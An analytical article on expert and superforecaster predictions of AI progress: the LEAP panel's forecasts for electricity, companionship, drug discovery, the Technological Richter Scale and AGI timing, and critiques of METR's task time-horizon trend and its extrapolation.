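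Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 candidates listed took part, a response rate close to that of the last AI Impacts survey. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Weighting raised their share to 16%, but it is reliable only if the lab staff who answered think like the colleagues who didn't. Only twenty panel members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

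Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000. Both can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The accuracy prizes probably do little to improve the forecasts for 2040, since nobody will know for years which ones were accurate.

Each wave has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The institute's later waves covered subjects such as robotics, the economy, catastrophic risks (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and possible gains in health and wealth (*Experts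 Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

### Electricity, companionship and medicines in 2040

One question in the second wave was what share of US electricity will go to training and running AI systems in 2027, 2030 and 2040. Nobody publishes an official figure, so the institute gave respondents its own estimate of 1% for 2024. The share includes all electricity used by servers built for AI, whatever they are running. The institute will resolve the question for each date using credible reports, such as those from the US Energy Information Administration. If it finds none, it will ask at least three specialists.

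Respondents also saw other people's forecasts before giving their own. One put the share for all US data centres, not just AI, at between 4.6% and 9.1% in 2030. The median expert's forecast for AI alone was 7%, almost exactly the middle of that range. This may be a coincidence or the result of anchoring. The institute showed respondents no forecasts that went as far as 2040.

The table gives the median expert's forecasts for electricity and two other quantities. The last row comes from the fourth wave, held in November and December 2025 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

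| Quantity | Starting value | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US electricity | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |

Growth slows after 2030 in all three rows, most of all for electricity. AI's share of the country's electricity doubles about every two years as it rises from 1% to 7% over six years, then about every thirteen years as it rises to 12% over the next ten. The experts were right to expect growth to slow by 2040, because the earlier rate would have taken the share to about 180%. It is much less clear why growth should slow around 2030, when the share is only 7%. Perhaps they had a real obstacle in mind, such as the time it takes to build power stations. They may also have been reluctant to write down a very large number, which would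 be consistent with exponential growth bias.

Even the more cautious experts expected a large rise. A quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 8% or less for 2040, but 8% is still eight times the starting share. For comparison, Texas uses about 13% of US electricity.

The starting figure for companionship comes from a July 2025 poll in which 6% of US adults said they used AI for companionship at least once a day. Respondents decided what counted as companionship. The Forecasting Research Institute will accept later polls that also mention emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships, and this wider wording could raise the figure even if use does not change. A high forecast also does not imply optimism, since the institute found in spring 2026 that 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, though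 more than half thought AI's overall effect on the United States would be positive.

Experts disagreed more widely about medicines. In the second wave, they forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. Their median forecast for 2040 was 25%, but a quarter of experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. The median superforecaster said 45%, although superforecasters mostly expected the same progress as experts or less.

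Individual experts were unsure of their own answers too. On the drug question, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a share below 10% and a 25% chance of one above 43%. To separate this doubt from disagreement between experts, Murphy and colleagues take the pooled distribution of all the answers and split its variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

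Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 50%, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of their individual variances is 400. Their means each lie 20 points from the overall mean of 30%, so the variance of the means is also 400, and disagreement accounts for half of the total variance of 800. Disagreement between experts accounted for 52% of the variance on the drug question and 51% across all questions of this kind.

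One expert's range therefore reflects only about half the variance. To cover the whole panel's views, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.4 times as large. Even that may be too small, since people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

The experts' fields appear to explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among the four kinds of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small enough that the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

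### The Technological Richter Scale

To cover AI's effect on society more broadly than electricity and drug sales do, the panel used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level stands for a much larger impact than the one below. Respondents divided 100% among six levels according to the net impact they thought AI would have by the end of 2040.

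| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | An event that defines an epoch | The rise of humans |

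In summer 2025, experts on average gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8, including a 32% chance of level 9 or 10. The public gave 43% and 22%. The institute will never settle this question, because it considers the answer inherently subjective. It offered prizes only for thoughtful rationales.

It asked the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 70% on level 8 or above. Some of the respondents had changed, so a cleaner comparison uses only the people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. Each person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities that person gave them.

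| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The scale has no units, so the size of these changes is hard to judge. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 would correspond to about 60% more impact and a rise of 0.39 to about two and a half times as much. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level also rose, from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

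Individual answers changed far more than the averages, in which increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, the difference between social media and electricity on the scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Some of these people had presumably changed their minds, but others may just have read the vague levels differently the second time.

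The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument did not bring the two sides closer. New AI models may have changed the superforecasters' minds when arguments had not. But the institute also publishes each wave's results, so panelists could see what the others had said, as in a Delphi study. The convergence is therefore weaker evidence than if the two groups had reached the same view independently.

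### When the panel expects artificial general intelligence

In the spring 2026 wave, respondents also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed. They then gave percentiles for the year, assuming this would happen.

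The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it will have happened by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. These are conditional forecasts, and to turn one into an ordinary probability a reader has to multiply it by the chance of the condition:

P(AGI by 2039) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2039, given AGI before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

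The same sum gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it passes 50% in the late 2050s. The institute headed this result with the claim that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Someone who reads only the heading could easily think the chance reaches 50% in 2050, which is several years too early.

For a single expert the multiplication is exact, but for a panel it is only approximate. The person with the median answer to the first question need not be the person with the median answer to the second. Suppose there are three experts:

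| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if before 2100 | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 57% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 25%, as on the real panel, and their product is 20%, but the median of the last column is 10%. If A and C swapped their answers to the second question, and B had answered 95% and C 40% to the first, the medians of the first two columns would stay the same but the median of the last would rise to about 24%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median. Without those individual products, "about 20%" is a reasonable but imprecise reading.

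Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median year of 2047. In the same wave, they forecast an earlier date than experts did for AI completing software tasks that take a person eight hours. By contrast, in 2022 superforecasters expected slower progress than AI experts did.

LEAP's AGI date is later than the AI Impacts date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, even though LEAP set an easier target, with no physical tasks and a looser limit on cost. This is probably partly because LEAP reports medians, while AI Impacts reports an average, which a minority with very early dates can pull forward. LEAP's date is also for when a majority of a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after the first such system goes on sale.

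### The evidence behind high and low forecasts

Respondents wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves, including over 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words. Murphy and colleagues sort the arguments by theme and report that "many" or "some" respondents made each one, mostly without counts. This makes it hard to tell how many experts hold each argument, though the rationales are good evidence of which arguments experts use. Respondents who gave high forecasts and those who gave low ones often started from the same facts.

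**Benchmark trends.** FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. By the time the panel first saw the question, the best AI score on the first three tiers had risen from almost nothing to 19% in less than a year. One expert with a high forecast expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%. Experts with low forecasts commonly wrote that the fastest progress was over and the S-curve was already flattening.

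Both sides were describing an S-curve but disagreed about its ceiling, which the rise from nothing to 19% was not enough to determine. A logistic curve gains points fastest at half its ceiling, so if the ceiling is 100%, growth is still speeding up at a score of 19%. The low forecast makes sense only if current methods have a much lower ceiling, somewhere under 40%. Some respondents did believe this, arguing that language models reproduce patterns and that advanced mathematics needs new concepts. Extrapolating from trends proved more accurate in at least one early test, a set of hard programming problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon matched the score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

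Experts also drew different conclusions from the same trend. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that AI models can complete, and panelists on both sides accepted that its trend pointed to tasks of weeks or months by about 2030. One took this as support for rapid progress in all areas. Another thought that a world with such systems would still be one of moderate progress. They disagreed about what a system that can do a month of programming would be able to do outside programming. Similarly, one expert thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five, while another called the progress over much the same period immense.

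Some panelists thought the money and talent flowing into AI made it certain to be at least a "technology of the decade". Another wrote that 2025 was "peak AI hype" and that the hype would not last five more years. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 in 2030, and respondents were again divided. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some attributed the building boom and high company valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. High spending is consistent with either view, at least until it is clear whether the revenue will follow.

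**Statements by AI companies.** Leaders of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years. Some forecasters with high estimates treated such remarks as inside information, including Hassabis's statement that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics. Forecasters with low estimates pointed to failed predictions. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code a "fantastic dud", and another cited Elon Musk's record on self-driving cars.

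Both readings have some merit, since a company's head knows about unreleased systems but also needs investors. Scoring each leader's past statements, as LEAP scores its panelists, could separate the two, but most such statements are too vague to score.

**Energy and data.** Slow-progress forecasters often expected electricity to be the main bottleneck, followed by the cost of computing and a shortage of good training data. Rapid-progress forecasters accepted that these constraints exist but expected competing companies and countries to spend enough to remove them. Slow-progress forecasters stressed how little careful human reasoning is available to train on, while rapid-progress forecasters expected companies to generate the data they need. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a shortage that money can remove in three years could decide a forecast for 2030 but hardly matters to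 one for 2040.

**Adoption.** Two forecasts of the number of self-driving taxis Waymo will have at the end of 2030 differ ninefold because one assumes exponential growth and the other linear growth. One expert noted that Waymo, Google's sister company, had 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year. Continuing at that rate gives about 104,000 cars by the end of 2030, enough for 18% of US ride-hailing trips. Another expert thought growth would be closer to linear, since Waymo has to adapt its system to each new city, and even to individual junctions. If the company kept adding 2,000 cars a year, it would have 11,500 at the end of 2030 and provide about 2% of trips.

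Low forecasters extended this argument to the whole economy. One wrote that a bottleneck matters more as everything around it speeds up, just as a blocked canal delays more trade when there is more shipping. If AI eliminated eight months of a ten-month project, the other two months would remain however clever the AI became, so the project would finish only five times as fast. High forecasters replied that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. They also expected AI to improve itself, and one complained that people "fundamentally don't think in exponentials".

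**Historical comparisons.** One forecaster with low estimates saw current AI as an extension of the internet, a far better way to search what people have already written. Another pointed out that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, and computers took about 25 years to have their effect. At that pace, much of the impact of a technology that took off in 2022 would still be to come in 2040. Forecasters with high estimates thought such comparisons were misleading because earlier inventions did not add to intelligence itself. One suggested that AI could do for both goods and services what the Industrial Revolution did for goods alone.

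Panelists also disagreed about how much AI mattered in 2025. Many high forecasters thought it had already reached level 7 on the Richter scale, and a few made a case for level 8, while low forecasters often put it at level 5 or 6. Someone who thinks AI already matters as much as credit cards (level 7) needs to forecast a rise of only one level for it to match electricity (level 8) by 2040. Better evidence about the future won't resolve this part of the disagreement, because it is about how to describe AI in 2025.

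### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Respondents in the first wave were also asked which of three scenarios would best fit how AI develops by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A capability counts if a system is about as reliable as a suitable professional in 2025 and costs no more.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
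| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Steady inventions, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Household robots | Slow, with some human help | As fast as most people at simple chores | Faster than most people, in any home |

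Each scenario combines abilities that may not arrive together. Several panelists expected robots to lag behind software, and one who predicted rapid progress in most areas predicted only moderate progress in robotics. Respondents therefore had to choose the scenario that matched best overall, even if that match was poor. For example, if AI had stopped improving in 2025, the slow scenario would have been the closest of the three, even though it includes robots that can load a dishwasher.

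Because no outside measurement will show which scenario came true, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask the panel in December 2030, or a similar panel if that one no longer exists, and use its votes as the answer. This method is called intersubjective resolution. In the reciprocal scoring of the 2022 tournament, people tried to match forecasts that others were making at the same time, whereas the 2030 panel will have seen what happened. The method lets the institute score a question that would otherwise have no answer, and reward people for getting it right.

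The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. For rapid progress, superforecasters answered 14% and the public 26%. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities rather than predicted shares of panelists, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

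In November 2025 a reader pointed out in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, that the report had left out the words "best matching" and that the figures were not probabilities. A forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote, the reader noted, doesn't mean that he had a 55% chance of winning the election.

The two quantities can be far apart. If p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it anyway, then the expected share is p × a + (1 − p) × b. Three people with very different views can all arrive at 23%:

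| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 19% | 23% |
| 20% | 90% | 6% | 23% |
| 40% | 55% | 2% | 23% |

The expected share is the best answer only under some scoring rules. The person in the middle row should answer 23% if the organisers penalise squared error, but 6% if they penalise absolute error, because 6% is the share in the likelier case. Few people would work this out during a survey that also asks them to read three long scenarios.

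The institute accepted the criticism and reworded both the paper and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The critics welcomed the change, and one of them, who writes as titotal, published a detailed account of the error. The error affected one question and did not affect the forecasts for electricity, companionship and drugs.

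New wording in the report can't change how respondents understood the question in 2025. If the people who wrote the survey confused shares with chances, some respondents probably did too, so the 23% may well mix the two. Different readings might also explain why the public appeared to expect faster progress than the experts on this question, which it did on few others. A second question asking each respondent directly for the probability of rapid progress would have been easy to add. Nobody could have scored the answers, but the panel had already accepted that limitation for the Richter scale.

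## How forecasters read one growth curve: METR's task time horizon

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's high and low forecasters both cited the same trend, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's chart plots the length of software task each new AI model can complete against the model's release date. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the next points on the chart, so we can already compare some of its forecasts with measurements.

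### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks in the set it used in early 2026, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

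METR then has each AI model attempt every task six times, and a program scores the results. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, α reflects the model's capability, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, that factor is about five, and a model with a five-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

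A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

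METR also warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of someone's job. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so they take longer than someone who knows the project would. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased.

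### From seven months to 3.6 months

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Its 170 tasks soon became too easy. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of those 31.

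The new set changed the doubling time, but not over every period:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly change, because METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023. In the second row, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

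The choice of period affects the doubling time even more than the choice of tasks. The original 170 tasks give a doubling time of more than six months or of 109 days (3.6 months), depending on the period. The headline figures of March 2025 and November 2026 therefore differ mostly because the first is a six-year average and the second is a recent trend. The difference isn't evidence that growth sped up during 2026.

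By early 2026, METR's task set had few tasks that were too hard for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that should take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

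METR built a set with harder tasks for the November report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in this set are also estimates.

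The old and new figures are not fully consistent. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives nearly 70 hours by November, but the new figure is 27. The same growth from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, gives 30 hours. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length, so a single line drawn through both sets will give the wrong growth rate.

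The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not account for the possibility that METR's better workers attempted the harder tasks, which would make the human times too short only for the longer tasks and so change the estimated growth rate.

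Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

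The flat stretch could have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, since the best models were passing through it then. It can't explain the speed of progress in 2025, which took place above it. On the 228 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, although both estimates have wide intervals.

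### What people do with an exponential curve

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extend such curves. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000. In their experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

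The error is larger when growth is faster, and METR's time horizon grows faster than the pollution index did, even if it doubles only every seven months.

People guessed no better if they dealt with growth processes in their daily work, or if Wagenaar and Sagaria had explained exponential growth to them. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 that showing more points on the curve didn't help either.

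Later researchers found the same bias where money was at stake. A $100 deposit at 10% interest grows to $418 in fifteen years, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest would expect only $250. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions like this. They estimated that about a third ignored compounding entirely. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman had found, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

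In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought Covid-19 was spreading roughly linearly. Telling people about this bias raised their estimates, which is more encouraging than the 1975 result. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when told how long cases took to double than when told the growth rate. METR reports its trend as a doubling time, so its readers may also make slightly smaller errors.

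Logarithmic scales confuse many people, even though they turn exponential growth into a straight line that is easy to extend. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. Most AI researchers read logarithmic charts routinely, so this result may not apply to them.

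No published experiment seems to have tested AI forecasters for exponential growth bias. An organiser could easily do so by showing METR's data to two halves of a panel, labelled as a bacterial count for the first group and correctly for the second. If the first group extended the curve correctly and the second forecast less growth, the second group's caution would reflect beliefs about AI rather than bad arithmetic.

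### How fast extrapolation error grows

Even a forecaster who simply extends the trend line will miss, and the error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond calculated how much it grows. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with variance K². A forecaster averages the changes over the past m years to estimate μ, then extends that rate τ years ahead.

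Two errors follow. The shocks of the next τ years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every one of the τ years. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so this part contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

METR's first paper had about six years of data, so this calculation uses m = 6. One year ahead, the variance is (1 + 1/6)K², or about 1.17K². Fifteen years ahead, it is (15 + 225/6)K², or 52.5K², which is 45 times as large and makes the typical error 6.7 times as large on the logarithmic scale. Misjudging the growth rate accounts for about 14% of the variance one year ahead and 71% fifteen years ahead.

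In terms of time horizons, suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The typical error is then a factor of about 1.5 after one year and 12 after fifteen. A 95% range for 2040 would extend about 140-fold in each direction.

Under the same formula, using only the latest two years of data instead of six raises the variance at fifteen years from 52.5K² to 127.5K². A forecaster who thinks that growth really changed in 2024 should accept the larger variance, but one who thinks the 2024 results were due to chance should use the longer record.

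Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past costs for more than fifty technologies. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts, once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. Models of this kind also forecast energy costs better than experts did. But these models assume that μ never changes. After fifteen years, doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven gives a result about 20 million times larger, a much bigger difference than a 140-fold error. A forecast for 2040 therefore depends much more on whether the growth rate changes than on the scatter around the trend.

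### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that growth in the time horizon had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of the 15 models in METR's data that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The fit put the turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR avoids logistic fits because it sees no sign of a slowdown in its data and because small differences in the early part of a logistic curve can produce very different ceilings.

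The disagreement comes partly from how each side measures error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in minutes, so a 10% miss adds 0.04 to the total for a two-minute horizon and 289 for a 170-minute horizon. Their S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve had by far the smallest error in minutes, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways isn't fair.

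We can test the curve because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's horizons on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The ceiling must therefore be around 200 minutes.

| Model | METR published the result in | 50% horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 1.5 |
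| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.6 |
| Best public model, new tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours | 8 |

The first three horizons are METR's revised figures, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The result for Opus 4.5 was public before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, but its interval was wide enough to include 200 minutes. The simple S-curve failed as a forecast within weeks, when the result for Opus 4.6 had an interval entirely above five hours.

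Their second model is more interesting. It treats a model's ability as a product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁·b(d)·[1 + γ₂·r(d)]

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. Base ability, b, and reasoning, r, both follow S-curves, and r applies only to reasoning models. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

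Ge and colleagues also prove a general result for a simplified version, in which several equal S-curves with evenly spaced turning points multiply together. Growth is exponential at first. Each time one technology levels off, the growth rate falls a step, and after the last one growth stops. On this view, the long straight line on METR's chart comes from a series of separate inventions, and extending it assumes that people will keep making new ones.

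This model has also predicted poorly, though the test is rougher. METR's seven-month trend, continued from about three hours in November 2025, reaches five or six hours by June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its ceiling and base ability would have nearly stopped growing, so their product, the time horizon, could only roughly double, to perhaps eleven hours. The best public models reached 27 hours by November, on tasks that seem, if anything, harder for their length. Growth has also been faster since 2024 than before, whereas the simplified version of the model only allows it to slow.

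Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative and called continued exponential growth plausible too. They also point out that we can judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming only from knowledge of the field. Their dates turned out to be wrong, but that doesn't make the trend on METR's chart any more likely to last.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

The most discussed candidate for the next advance is AI that speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying this inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused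 it.

Feedback of this kind would make doubling times shrink. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the times would add up to 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, and the curve would become infinitely steep in three years. Some limit would stop real growth before then, but the example shows how far a small, steady acceleration could take it. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that a plain exponential fitted METR's data much better than a curve of this general type. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic began after that.

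The evidence for feedback is strong, but weaker than it first looks. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without. If the pace of progress has only doubled, either those estimates are too high or something else holds research back, such as a wait for chips. The model was also new, so its effect may not have shown up yet. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Naam cites work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

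The horizon could also grow quickly for reasons built into the measure. If a task is a chain of steps and one failed step ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of finishing a chain ten times as long, about 693 steps.

Cotra, who works at METR, adds that very long tasks may not be hard in a different way from shorter ones. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among ten people, but a project of several months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents can reliably do 80 hours of work and hand it on to each other, they might manage projects of almost any size, and the horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will fully work, because someone still has to divide the project well, and that alone could take months.

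### Reasons to expect slower growth

Part of the recent rapid growth may be a one-off. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. If that training grows from 1% of a developer's computing to 50%, it grows fiftyfold on top of any growth in the total. After that one-time jump, it can grow no faster than the developer's total computing.

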